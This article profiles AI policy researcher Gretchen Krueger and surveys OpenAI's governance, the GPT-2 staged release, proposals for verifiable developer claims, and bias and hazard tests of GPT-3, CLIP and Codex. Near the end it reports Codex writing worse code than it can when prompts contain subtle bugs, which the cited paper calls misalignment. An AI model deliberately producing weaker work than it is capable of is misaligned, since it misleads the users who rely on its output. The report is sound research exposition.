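# Gretchen Krueger: AI policy research at OpenAI, 2019 to 2024, and after

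## Krueger's career before OpenAI, and the company she joined in 2019

Gretchen Krueger is an AI policy researcher who worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from 2019 until she resigned in May 2024. She mainly studies accountability in AI development, which covers who answers for the harm an AI system does and how people outside a company can check what its managers tell them. She co-wrote papers on releasing and testing AI models. She is now an independent researcher and supports people who resist the race to build more powerful AI.

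Krueger worked for New York City's Economic Development Corporation, at the AI Now Institute and on OpenAI's Policy Research team, according to *Gretchen Krueger*, a profile on the website of the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard University's research center for internet and society. The profile gives no dates. Her dates at OpenAI come from the signature page of *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), an open letter to two state attorneys general that opposed the company's restructuring and that Krueger signed. She was at AI Now by December 2018, when the institute credited her in its annual report. The city job presumably came earlier, since the profile lists the two AI posts in reverse order and the city job after them. The corporation is a nonprofit that invests in neighborhoods and infrastructure and promotes growth in new industries, according to the City of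 New York's *New York City Economic Development Corporation*. No reliable public source gives Krueger's education, her job title at the corporation or the years she spent there.

After OpenAI she went to Harvard, where the Berkman Klein Center (2024) announced her as a fellow from September 1, 2024. Her project was to map the human and technical systems around AI and how they contribute to risks that people often blame on the models themselves. She remains an affiliate of the center and volunteers at Evitable, an AI-risk nonprofit founded by her brother, the AI professor David Krueger, according to its fundraising page on Manifund.

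### AI Now and its 2018 report

In 2018 AI Now was a research institute at New York University that studied the social effects of AI, with work on bias, civil rights, labor and the safety of critical infrastructure. Its founders, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, led it while also holding posts at Microsoft Research and Google, respectively, so it was closer to the industry than its criticism of it might suggest. The institute is today a nonprofit and states that neither funders nor host institutions dictate its findings.

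The institute's third annual report appeared that December. It has ten named authors, and the title page credits Krueger and a colleague, Alex Campolo, with research assistance. The credit is evidence that she worked on the report, but not that she shared its opinions.

*AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) argued that an "accountability gap" was opening between the people who build and profit from AI systems and the people most likely to suffer from them. It attributed the gap to weak regulation, a highly concentrated industry, poor governance inside technology companies, unequal power between those companies and the public, and a cultural divide between engineers and the people the systems are used on. In one of its cases, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement had altered a risk-assessment program so that it recommended detention for every immigrant in custody.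 In another, a British voice-recognition system meant to detect immigration fraud had led to thousands of cancelled visas and to mistaken deportations. A person harmed by such an error may not know whether to blame the vendor, the agency or the official, and trade-secret law can stop them from examining the software.

Whittaker and colleagues then made ten recommendations. They wanted national laws on facial recognition with strong oversight, clear limits and public transparency. In their view, communities should be able to reject the technology outright, and a posted notice should not count as consent. They were harsher on affect recognition, software said to detect personality, emotion or mental health from a face. They said no robust science supported such claims, and warned against using the software in hiring, insurance, education and policing.

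They thought ethics guidelines alone change little at companies. Published principles had multiplied during 2018, but the studies they cited found little measurable effect on how developers write software unless a company tied the principles to workplace practice and had some way to enforce them. They therefore asked for external ethics boards, independent monitoring, and seats for ordinary employees on boards of directors. They also wanted outside experts to be free to audit important systems and publish the results, and wanted vendors selling to government to waive trade secrecy where it blocks an audit.

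The recommendation on workers responded to that year's employee organizing at technology companies. Google employees had protested against Project Maven, a contract to build AI for the US military's drone surveillance, and staff at Amazon, Salesforce and Microsoft had asked their employers to drop contracts with the immigration agency. Whittaker and colleagues wanted companies to protect such organizing, as well as conscientious objectors and whistleblowers. They said workers should have a right to know what they are building and to refuse the work without retaliation.

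Another recommendation covered what the report calls the "full stack supply chain", meaning the training data, models, energy and low-paid labor behind a finished product. An audit of the product alone will miss much of this. Krueger's Harvard project six years later, on the systems surrounding AI models, has a similar focus, though the similarity doesn't prove that the report influenced it. The remaining proposals dealt with truth in advertising, discrimination in technology workplaces, funding for litigation and community groups, and a wider range of disciplines in university AI programs.

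The report surveys one year's incidents and research, mostly American. It shows that these harms happened but gives little evidence of how common they were. In its first recommendation, Whittaker and colleagues called for existing agencies to regulate AI sector by sector, on the model of US aviation and highway safety regulators, because they thought a single national AI safety body would lack expertise in health, welfare or criminal justice. This approach still suits a program with one job, such as scoring immigrants for detention, but it is less suited to general-purpose systems like those OpenAI was building, because a hospital, a school and a police force may all use the same system, and a flaw in it belongs to no particular sector.

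### OpenAI's charter and its new structure

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Altman gave part of the reasoning in an email that May, which Hedley and colleagues quote in *Not for Private Gain*. He thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and concluded that it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. According to her profile at the Berkman Klein Center, Krueger has long challenged that assumption of inevitability. If she already did so in 2019, she joined a company whose founding argument she at least partly doubted.

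In a charter published in 2018, OpenAI said its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI said its primary duty was to humanity, and it committed to avoiding uses of AI that harm people or unduly concentrate power. It would consider its mission fulfilled even if someone else built AGI, provided that OpenAI's work had helped.

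The most unusual promise was that OpenAI would stop competing with another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project came close to AGI first. OpenAI feared a late race to AGI that would leave no time for safety precautions. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The promise is more specific than most corporate principles, but OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was value-aligned and how close it was, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements.

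The charter also contained an argument for building the technology at all. To influence how AGI affects society, OpenAI held, it had to be at the front of AI research, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". The difficulty is plain enough: staying at the front means racing, and a race was what the charter warned against. (OpenAI revised its principles in 2026. A comparison on index.vn found that the new text replaces many of the company's own commitments with suggestions for the whole industry.)

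Staying at the forefront also cost more than donors would give. According to *Not for Private Gain*, OpenAI had raised $130.5 million as a nonprofit. On March 11, 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, because it expected to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff. The new company would employ most of the staff and could take money from investors, on two main conditions.

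One was a cap on returns. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected later rounds to have lower caps. But a hundredfold return is extremely rare, and the cap has no effect on smaller returns.

That made the other condition, nonprofit control, the more important one. The nonprofit's board governed the for-profit arm, whose first legal duty was to advance the charter. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the charter came first, even at the expense of their own stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial interest, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. In March 2019 the board had eight members, three of them OpenAI employees (Altman, Brockman and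 the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever). Hedley and colleagues explain that, under charity law, the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and California, where it held its assets, could enforce the directors' duty to the public. Hedley and colleagues opposed a later change to this structure, but their account of the 2019 rules closely follows OpenAI's own announcement.

Fortune (2026) compared the mission statements in OpenAI's filings and found that those for 2018 and 2019 still described its goal as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". That could remain true of the nonprofit, which had no shareholders, but it was harder to reconcile with a subsidiary whose purpose was to attract people who wanted a financial return.

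The arrangement was a serious attempt at internal accountability by the standard of AI Now's recommendations three months earlier. It went further than an ethics code because it had legal force. However, the announcement included no role for outside auditors and no board seat reserved for rank-and-file staff. Outsiders who wanted to know whether OpenAI was keeping to its charter still depended largely on what it chose to disclose. Krueger's research at OpenAI came to include how outsiders could check such things.

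### Language models and the work of the policy staff

Much of that research concerned language models, which are computer programs that predict text. In training, the program works through a huge collection of writing and, at each point, assigns a probability to every word that might come next (strictly, to every fragment of a word). The training procedure then slightly adjusts the millions or billions of numbers inside the program so that the word that actually follows would get a higher probability next time. After enough training, the program can write by picking a likely word, adding it to the text, and repeating the process with the longer text. Nobody has to program it for a particular task. If a user types the opening of a news story, the program continues the story, and if the user types a question, the continuation may well be an answer. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models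 trained further to follow instructions.

This generality made the models hard to govern, and OpenAI had staff working on this problem. In March 2019 the for-profit arm had around 100 employees working on capabilities, safety and policy. The policy staff dealt with the governance of AI systems, which included explaining the technology to governments. A year earlier, in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) had addressed a US House subcommittee on behalf of OpenAI about ethics, AI's effects on work, and the need to measure and forecast AI progress.

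Jack Clark, by then policy director, described the division of labor in *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded on the day OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2. He spent perhaps half his time talking to policymakers as a kind of translator. In his experience, companies usually sent a lobbyist who did not understand the technology, while their engineers did not understand how laws get made. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage did more of the underlying research.

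One aim of that research, Brundage said, was to find properties of AI that matter for policy regardless of what a given model can do. Once a developer has trained a system, copying it is easy, so a decision to publish is hard to take back. A program can also produce text far faster than any person, so a model that writes no better than a mediocre human might still do harm by producing so much of it.

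The three did not share all of AI Now's views. AI Now had celebrated workers who resisted a military contract, while Clark thought AI researchers talked too little with the military and that refusing all contact would leave them without influence over the safety of autonomous weapons. But Brundage rejected the usual split between people who worry about present harms and people who worry about far more powerful future systems. Brundage argued that both problems involved the same companies and governments, and that the same remedies would often help, such as better norms for publishing research. If that is right, Krueger's move from AI Now to OpenAI was a smaller change than it looks.

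Brundage later became head of Policy Research, the team on which Krueger worked. In the SuperDataScience podcast episode *A.I. Policy at OpenAI*, Brundage said, "My team tries to understand the social impacts" of AI models. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage credited the Policy Research team and its successor with shaping how OpenAI released its products. The teams started OpenAI's external red teaming program, in which outsiders deliberately search a model for weaknesses, and drove the first several system cards, which report a model's risks and safeguards at its release. They also published research on the social effects of language models and on regulation. This account comes from the teams' own manager and does not identify Krueger's contributions.

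Brundage, who had helped write OpenAI's policies for reviewing its researchers' publications, said the constraints eventually became too tight for some topics Brundage cared about. Brundage thought some limits were reasonable in a company, but added that outsiders are right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake.

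## Papers on releasing models and checking developers' claims, 2019 to 2021

Between 2019 and 2021, Krueger co-wrote three papers on how people outside an AI developer can judge what it builds and what it promises, a problem that OpenAI's new structure had left open. One was a report on the release of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The others proposed ways to check what developers say about themselves. All three predate ChatGPT, and GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards, so the test results are out of date, though the questions about auditing are less so.

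### The staged release of GPT-2

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model it had trained on 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could continue a prompt coherently for a page or more, but even on familiar topics such as Brexit only about half its attempts were reasonable, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed the uses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and phishing. OpenAI therefore withheld the trained model, the training code and the dataset, and published only a much smaller version. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, no major research group was known to have kept AI work secret on safety grounds before.

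In May 2019, after the announcement, OpenAI adopted what it called staged release of the model. It would publish the smallest versions first, so that people could study each one before the next came out, and share the larger ones privately with selected partners in the meantime. Neither the announcement nor the May update lists Krueger among its authors. She is an author of the report on the experiment, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), which first appeared in August and which OpenAI revised in November. The revised version lists its 15 authors in descending order of contribution, with Irene Solaiman first, Brundage and Clark next, and Krueger eighth.

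| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | none reported |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. OpenAI's early posts gave 117 million and 345 million for the two smallest versions. The date of the final release comes from Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). The credibility scores come from a survey by Cornell University researchers, who asked people to rate text from three of the four sizes.

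An earlier Cornell survey by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain compared GPT-2's articles with real journalism. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for articles from the New York Times. A person had generated the GPT-2 samples and chosen which ones to show. This reasonably imitates how a disinformation operation would work, but it makes the model's output seem more credible than it typically is.

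The later scores made OpenAI more willing to release the full model, which rated only 0.19 points above the version already public. One weakness in this reasoning is that each comparison started from OpenAI's last release, so several small steps could add up to a rise that nobody would have approved all at once. The score rose by 0.84 points from the 355-million-parameter model to the full one. Credibility ratings also don't measure whether readers changed their minds.

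OpenAI also trained a second language model to tell GPT-2's output from web pages written by people. In November, the company wrote that this detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but in August it had estimated that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. A detector would need to be that accurate because most text is genuine. Suppose a website carries a million posts, 1% of them synthetic, and a detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 synthetic posts but also flags 49,500 genuine ones, so about five in six flagged posts are genuine. At 99.9% accuracy, about one in eleven would be. A forger can also make detection harder by changing how the model picks its words or by training it further.

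To study extremist misuse, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2, meaning they trained the finished model further on small collections of white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist text. The resulting models wrote propaganda for each ideology. Automatic detectors did poorly on the text, although their results could still give an expert reason to suspect that someone was using a model. The study showed that extremists could generate propaganda this way, but not whether the propaganda would recruit anyone.

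OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse during the nine months. People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but the company saw no code or instructions for doing so. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. For most of that period, the public had only the weaker versions.

### Hype, and harm to research

Many researchers had disliked the decision from the start. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), written the day after the announcement, described the reaction among academic language researchers as largely negative. Some thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI must have withheld it to attract press coverage. In a post that The Next Web quoted, the language researcher Matt Gardner complained that journalists had received early access to the results while no researcher Gardner knew of had seen the large model.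 According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), people in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to set a norm, even if they doubted that this model was especially risky.

The charge that secrecy hindered research is easier to assess than the charge of hype, which depends on motives. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate, argued to MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed imitators, because large language models were the best tools for spotting text that such models had written (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019). OpenAI's own tests gave this some support, since its detectors improved when they trained on the larger models' output. But in May OpenAI had published large samples of text from all four sizes of the model, so people could work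 on detection without the model itself.

Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues built their own version of the full GPT-2 model and made it public in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. In *OpenGPT-2*, they pointed out that delaying a model's release protects people only if the model is hard to replicate. OpenAI knew of more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model of the same kind with 8.3 billion parameters.

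OpenAI had anticipated this. It said in February that others could reproduce the work, and that it only hoped to limit who did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences. Clark's defense was broader. If researchers ever build AGI, Clark told MIT Technology Review, they will need past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and since there were none in AI, OpenAI had to create one. (Clark co-founded Anthropic, a rival AI company, in 2021.)

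Staged release gained about six months as a security measure. It worked better as a rehearsal, since two other groups with similar models, Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, explicitly took a similar approach. But no common rule followed. In May 2022, Stanford CRFM's *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release* still objected to developers each setting release policy on their own. That same year, the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after its makers first offered limited access. Solaiman records that case in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a study of the options between keeping a model closed and opening it fully.

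The partnerships were also flawed because OpenAI chose which outsiders could examine the full model, and testers who depend on a company for access have a reason to soften their criticism. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access, partly so that auditors need not fear losing it after an unflattering finding.

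### From principles to verifiable claims

During the GPT-2 episode, outsiders largely had to rely on OpenAI's account of how dangerous the full model was. In April 2020, Brundage, Avin and colleagues treated this as a general problem of the industry in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which had 59 authors. Krueger was one of the five corresponding authors, who contributed equally and led the writing and editing. According to a note on the title page, authorship does not imply agreement with the whole report, except for the corresponding authors. The paper is therefore better evidence of Krueger's own views than anything else she had published by then. Her brother David Krueger, then at the University of Montreal, was one of the other 54 authors.

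More than 80 organizations had published ethical principles for AI by that time. Brundage and colleagues thought these principles were useful mainly because outsiders can hold a company to them. Like AI Now, they doubted that principles were enough. Principles are often vague about what to do in a given case, and outsiders seldom have the information to tell whether a company is following them. They argued that people who board an airplane trust the laws, norms and institutions around the manufacturer, not its publicity about safety. Recent crashes had shown that even these safeguards can fail.

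They wanted developers to make verifiable claims instead. These are statements specific enough to be shown false, and outsiders can use evidence and argument to judge how likely they are to be true. This standard is looser than mathematical proof. Verifiable claims matter to competing developers as well as the public, because a developer that cannot check whether its competitors are taking care may cut corners to keep up. OpenAI's promise to assist a safety-conscious rival faced the same difficulty of checking a competitor's safety practices.

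The report's ten recommendations cover institutions, software and hardware. The most important institutional one is the third-party audit. An independent auditor sees material that a company will not publish, then reports whether the company's claims are true. Whittaker and colleagues at AI Now had wanted vendors to waive trade secrecy where it blocked an audit of a government system. Brundage and colleagues accepted that developers have good reasons for some secrecy and proposed auditors as a way to check claims despite it. Companies can agree to this more easily, but it leaves the public relying on the auditor. The auditor could be a public body with the power to punish, or a private firm. Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield suggested a version in which a government sets the safety outcomes and private regulators compete to design the detailed oversight.

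The remaining institutional proposals deal with finding faults. Brundage and colleagues recommended that companies run red teaming exercises and share what they learn about doing them well. They also recommended that companies pay bounties to outsiders who discover bias or safety problems, as software firms already do for security bugs, and share reports of AI incidents. Companies have an incentive not to report incidents, because doing so embarrasses them and the lessons go to others. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggested that a neutral party collect the reports and remove the names.

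On the software side, they wanted standards for audit trails, which are logs of how people designed, trained and used a system, comparable to an aircraft's flight recorder. They also asked for more research on interpretability, the study of why a model produces a given output, but warned that a neat but false explanation can win undeserved trust. Their last software proposal concerned privacy techniques.

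The first hardware proposal was to equip the specialized chips that AI developers use with secure enclaves, sealed-off areas that protect data even from someone who controls the rest of the machine. The second was for at least one laboratory to account in detail for the computing power used in a single project. An auditor could then notice that a company has far more computing power than its declared projects need, and ask what the rest is used for. The third was for governments to fund computing for academics, who otherwise cannot test large models themselves.

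### Checking a privacy claim

Brundage and colleagues give the example of a developer who says that "user data is kept private". Suppose a hospital wants to use that developer's translation service for patients' letters. To check such a claim, Brundage and colleagues recommend a method from nuclear and aviation safety, in which an assessor breaks a broad claim into narrower ones, explains why these would support it, and asks for evidence on each.

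One narrower claim is that nobody at the company can read the letters during translation. To support this claim, the developer could run the translation inside a secure enclave. The hospital would then need an independent review of the software and proof that the enclave is running only that software. Remote attestation can provide that proof. The hardware uses a secret key to sign a measurement of the running program, and the hospital's expert compares that measurement with the one for the version the reviewers approved.

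Another is that the letters will not leak through the model. If the company trains on them, the model may memorize passages that a later user can extract. Federated learning lets the hospital keep the letters on its own computers and send back only the changes that training makes to the model. Those changes can still contain traces of the text, so the developer would also use differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide each individual's contribution.

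To see how the noise works, consider a survey in which each person flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and say yes for heads and no for tails. People whose true answer is yes will say yes three times in four, and those whose true answer is no will say yes one time in four. A recorded yes therefore doesn't prove that the person's true answer is yes. But if 35% of a large group say yes, the researcher can subtract the 25 points that come from the second coin, double the remainder, and estimate that the true share is 20%. In this survey, one person's data can make any result at most three times as likely. The setting that controls this limit is called the privacy budget. The hospital should ask what the model's privacy budget is, and ask for tests of how much the model has memorized.

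The remaining claim is that staff follow the rules, for example by deleting letters on time. Cryptography cannot verify this, so an auditor would have to read the logs and check that they are complete.

Even if all this evidence holds up, the hospital may have misunderstood the claim. Differential privacy hides whether a given patient's letter was in the data, but it does not stop anyone from inferring things about that patient from patterns in other people's letters. Brundage and colleagues point out that experts and the public may mean different things by "private", and that few people outside the field can tell.

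### Costs and limits

Checking developers' claims costs money, and Brundage and colleagues did not settle whether companies or taxpayers should pay for audits. The technical methods can also slow training and reduce accuracy. In one experiment they cite, training a small image model inside a secure enclave took 12.9 minutes per pass through the data rather than 12.3, and accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.8%. Those losses are tolerable, but the experiment used ordinary processors, and the specialized chips used for the largest models would need new security designs.

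They also acknowledged gaps in who had shaped the proposals. The project began with a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019, where fewer than a third of the participants were women and low-income communities had little representation. Krueger is not on the list of attendees.

They name three deeper limits in their conclusion. Narrow claims are easier to verify than broad ones, but people mostly care about the broad ones. A developer can show that a system passes a particular safety test far more easily than it can show that the system is safe. Claims that could be verified may go unchecked because customers often choose convenience. Even when someone proves a claim false, the people it harms may lack the power to make the company change. The authors looked to regulation to address this last problem.

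One could also object that the recommendations are very modest. On audits, its central proposal, the report called only for a task force to research the options. A company could praise the whole report and still give no outside auditor access. Brundage was still raising the problem when he left OpenAI for independent policy work in October 2024, writing that the difficulty of verifying safety levels encourages companies to cut corners, according to Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*.

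### The 2021 update in Science

*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) condensed and updated the report for the journal Science that December. Gretchen Krueger is fourth of its 12 authors, in a group of five equal contributors listed after Shahar Avin, the corresponding author. David Krueger is in a separate group of six. The paper discloses that Gretchen Krueger and Brundage received funding from OpenAI, which employed them at the time and had a clear interest in how AI companies might be audited.

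The update left out the three hardware proposals and focused on how information reaches the public. Under its plan, developers first improve their own practices and records. Auditors, bounty hunters and collectors of incident reports then check the results and report what they find, so that users no longer depend on the company's account. Avin and colleagues also set firmer conditions for a useful audit. People must be able to trust the auditors, auditors need strong incentives to report accurately and protection when they raise concerns, and a company that fails must face real consequences. The 2020 report had discussed auditors' incentives but gave less attention to what should follow a failed audit.

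They could also point to some progress. In July 2021, Twitter had offered bounties for finding bias in the program that cropped users' pictures. A public database of AI incidents had grown large enough for researchers to sort its cases by type of failure. Most important, the European Union's draft law on AI included incident sharing, audit trails and third-party auditors, which would make some of the voluntary measures mandatory.

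Avin and colleagues observed that trust in people, unlike trust in a machine, depends on their motives and integrity, but they left motives mostly outside the paper's scope. This omission limits the whole approach, because an audit that establishes what a company did last year is much weaker evidence of what its managers will do when a competitor pulls ahead.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) found that the market still could not distinguish responsible AI from an imitation of it, and so did not reward it. The paper attributes this partly to evaluators testing a model and its outputs in isolation, while people base their trust on what happens in the real world. It proposes independent certification, which would combine the existing checks into one signal that outsiders can verify.

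## Studies of what new models could do wrong, 2020 to 2024

Krueger worked on OpenAI's assessments of its own models while co-writing proposals for how outsiders could check AI developers. The assessments covered GPT-3, which writes text; CLIP, which labels pictures; Codex, which writes computer code; the image generator DALL·E 2; and GPT-4. Newer models have replaced all five, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

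### GPT-3

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and could often pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), lists each author's contributions and says that Krueger "edited and red-teamed the policy sections". For those sections, Sandhini Agarwal tested the model for bias and Ariel Herbert-Voss analyzed malicious use. Jack Clark led the work on ethical impacts and advised the other three.

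For the misuse study, the team monitored online forums where people discuss disinformation and computer fraud. As in the GPT-2 report, they found no successful misuse. Professional threat analysts saw no change in the operations of state-backed groups either. The team thought this was partly because the model was unreliable. If a propaganda bot writes nonsense even 1% of the time, someone still has to read everything it produces. They expected such groups to take more interest in later models, which would be more reliable.

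The researchers tested GPT-3 for gender bias by giving it openings such as "The detective was a" and comparing the probabilities that the next word would be male or female. A male word was more likely for 83% of the 388 occupations tested. The average logarithm of the female-to-male probability ratio was −1.11, so male words were typically about three times as likely (assuming natural logarithms). When the opening was "The competent detective was a", the average fell to −2.14, which made male words typically about eight and a half times as likely. Using "incompetent" instead left the average close to −1.11.

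In tests on race, words that appeared near "Black" had the lowest sentiment scores in five of seven models. This measure is crude because a passage about slavery scores as negative regardless of its attitude to Black people. Brown and colleagues called the whole bias analysis preliminary.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), which lists Krueger sixth of eight authors, describes risks the company found it had misjudged after two years of customers using GPT-3. It reports that OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3, often for purposes that its early risk assessments had not emphasized, such as spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation, and had limited the length of GPT-3's output because past propagandists had written long misleading articles. A pilot study then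 found that these limits had little effect on violations.

The admission is credible because it is unflattering. But the post gives no breakdown of the cases, and OpenAI was still exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents, so outsiders could not tell how common each kind of misuse was or how much the company had missed.

### How CLIP matches pictures to labels

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures from the internet and the text that accompanied them. Krueger was eleventh of the paper's 12 authors. One part of CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. At each training step, the computer compares every picture in a set of 32,768 with every text in the set. That makes more than a billion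 pairings, of which only 32,768 are correct. It then adjusts both parts of CLIP so that the lists become more similar for correct pairs and less similar for the others.

Once CLIP is trained, anyone can use it to sort pictures by typing in some labels, without supplying example pictures or training it further. CLIP turns each label into numbers, measures its similarity to the picture, and converts the similarities into probabilities that add up to 100%. It then picks the label with the highest probability. Because the probabilities only compare the labels provided, CLIP always picks one, even if they all fit badly.

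### Testing CLIP on faces

Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating CLIP*, studied how CLIP could affect people in photographs. Krueger is second of the six authors, but they do not say who did what. Most of the bias tests had already appeared in the original CLIP paper, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

The test used 10,000 pictures from FairFace, a collection of face photographs balanced by race, gender and age. CLIP assigned each picture one of 21 labels. Fourteen combined one of FairFace's seven racial categories with one of its two genders. The team added four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person").

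CLIP gave 4.9% of the faces a non-human label. The rates differed greatly by race:

| FairFace category | Non-human label | Crime-related label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% |

CLIP gave Black people's faces a non-human label almost twice as often as those of any other group. It gave crime-related labels most often to White and Indian people, and to 16.5% of men compared with 9.8% of women. It also gave crime-related labels to about 18% of people aged 20 or under, compared with about 12% of those between 20 and 60, and non-human labels to 14% of the younger group.

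None of the 21 labels described a child. The team therefore added the label "child" and ran the test again, without changing the model. Radford and colleagues reported that the share of children aged 3 to 9 who received a crime-related or non-human label fell from 35.0% to 4.3%. For ages 10 to 19, it fell from 29.5% to 14.7%. For people aged 30 and over, it fell by at most one percentage point.

An invented example shows how one label can have such an effect. Suppose a photograph of a five-year-old has a similarity of 0.25 to "animal" and 0.24 to the best of the adult labels, and that the other labels are too far behind to matter. CLIP multiplies the similarities by a factor that was capped at 100 in training, then applies an exponential function, so small differences become large ones. At the maximum factor, "animal" gets 73% of the probability and is the label CLIP chooses. If "child" is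 added with a similarity of 0.27, it gets 84% and "animal" drops to 11%, even though the photograph's similarity to "animal" is still 0.25.

A developer can cause harm just by forgetting a label. A photo app with labels for men, women and various animals, but none for children, could label a child as an animal, even if its developer meant no insult and the model does well on every standard test. This harm is easy to reduce, because anyone who notices the missing label can add it.

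Adding the label only halved the problem for teenagers, though. The team published the new results only by age, so it is unclear whether Black people still received non-human labels more often than others. Changing the other labels also does not make "criminal" a sensible label for a face, since a face does not show whether someone has committed a crime. Radford and colleagues gave the example of a department store that uses CLIP to pick out shoplifters, a task they thought might be unsuitable for AI.

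Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed any of this. CLIP identified gender correctly for more than 95% of the faces in every racial category, and was slightly more accurate for Black people (96.7%) than for White people (95.9%). Agarwal and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop calling a model "better" just because it scores higher on such tests, and should also consider who will use it and for what.

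They found a similar problem with photographs of members of the US Congress. When the model chose from 300 occupations and showed only labels with a probability of at least 4%, the top labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". When they lowered the cutoff to 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. A developer's choice of cutoff therefore affects how much of the model's bias users see.

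In the original paper, Radford and colleagues also tested CLIP for surveillance. CLIP chose the correct description of the main subject of security-camera images 91.8% of the time, but only 51.1% when the choices included a nearly correct one, such as a parking lot with a car of the wrong color. It named the celebrity in a photograph 59.2% of the time from 100 choices and 43.3% from 1,000, although nobody had trained it to recognize faces. Radford and colleagues thought specialized systems were better for most surveillance, but they worried that CLIP would help less skilled people build unusual surveillance tools for which no training data existed.

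Agarwal and colleagues said their experiments were not comprehensive and that different labels or wording could change the results. The original paper also criticized FairFace's categories as reductive. Neither team measured how often such errors happened in real products. The "child" result is still strong evidence for their main point, because the team changed only one thing and the effect was very large.

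### Codex and a method for ranking hazards

OpenAI made Codex by training a GPT model further on public code from GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. Its descendants powered GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reported that Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems on the first attempt. Krueger is the thirteenth of the paper's 58 authors.

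In their section on hazards, they first warned about over-reliance, because Codex could write code that looked right but did not do what the user wanted, and beginners were the least likely to notice. It could also write insecure code, or code that reflected stereotypes about gender and race. They did not think Codex, as capable as it was then, made malware much easier to develop. They expected only modest savings in labor, partly because programmers spend much of the day on work other than writing code.

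In one experiment, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of when a user's prompt contained code with subtle bugs, even if the prompt also told it to write correct code. That makes sense for a program trained to predict what comes next, since buggy code often continues with more bugs. Chen and colleagues called this misalignment, meaning that a model can do what the user wants but doesn't, as opposed to incompetence, meaning that it lacks the ability. The gap between what the models could write and what they did write grew with model size, so the researchers expected the problem to get worse as models improved.

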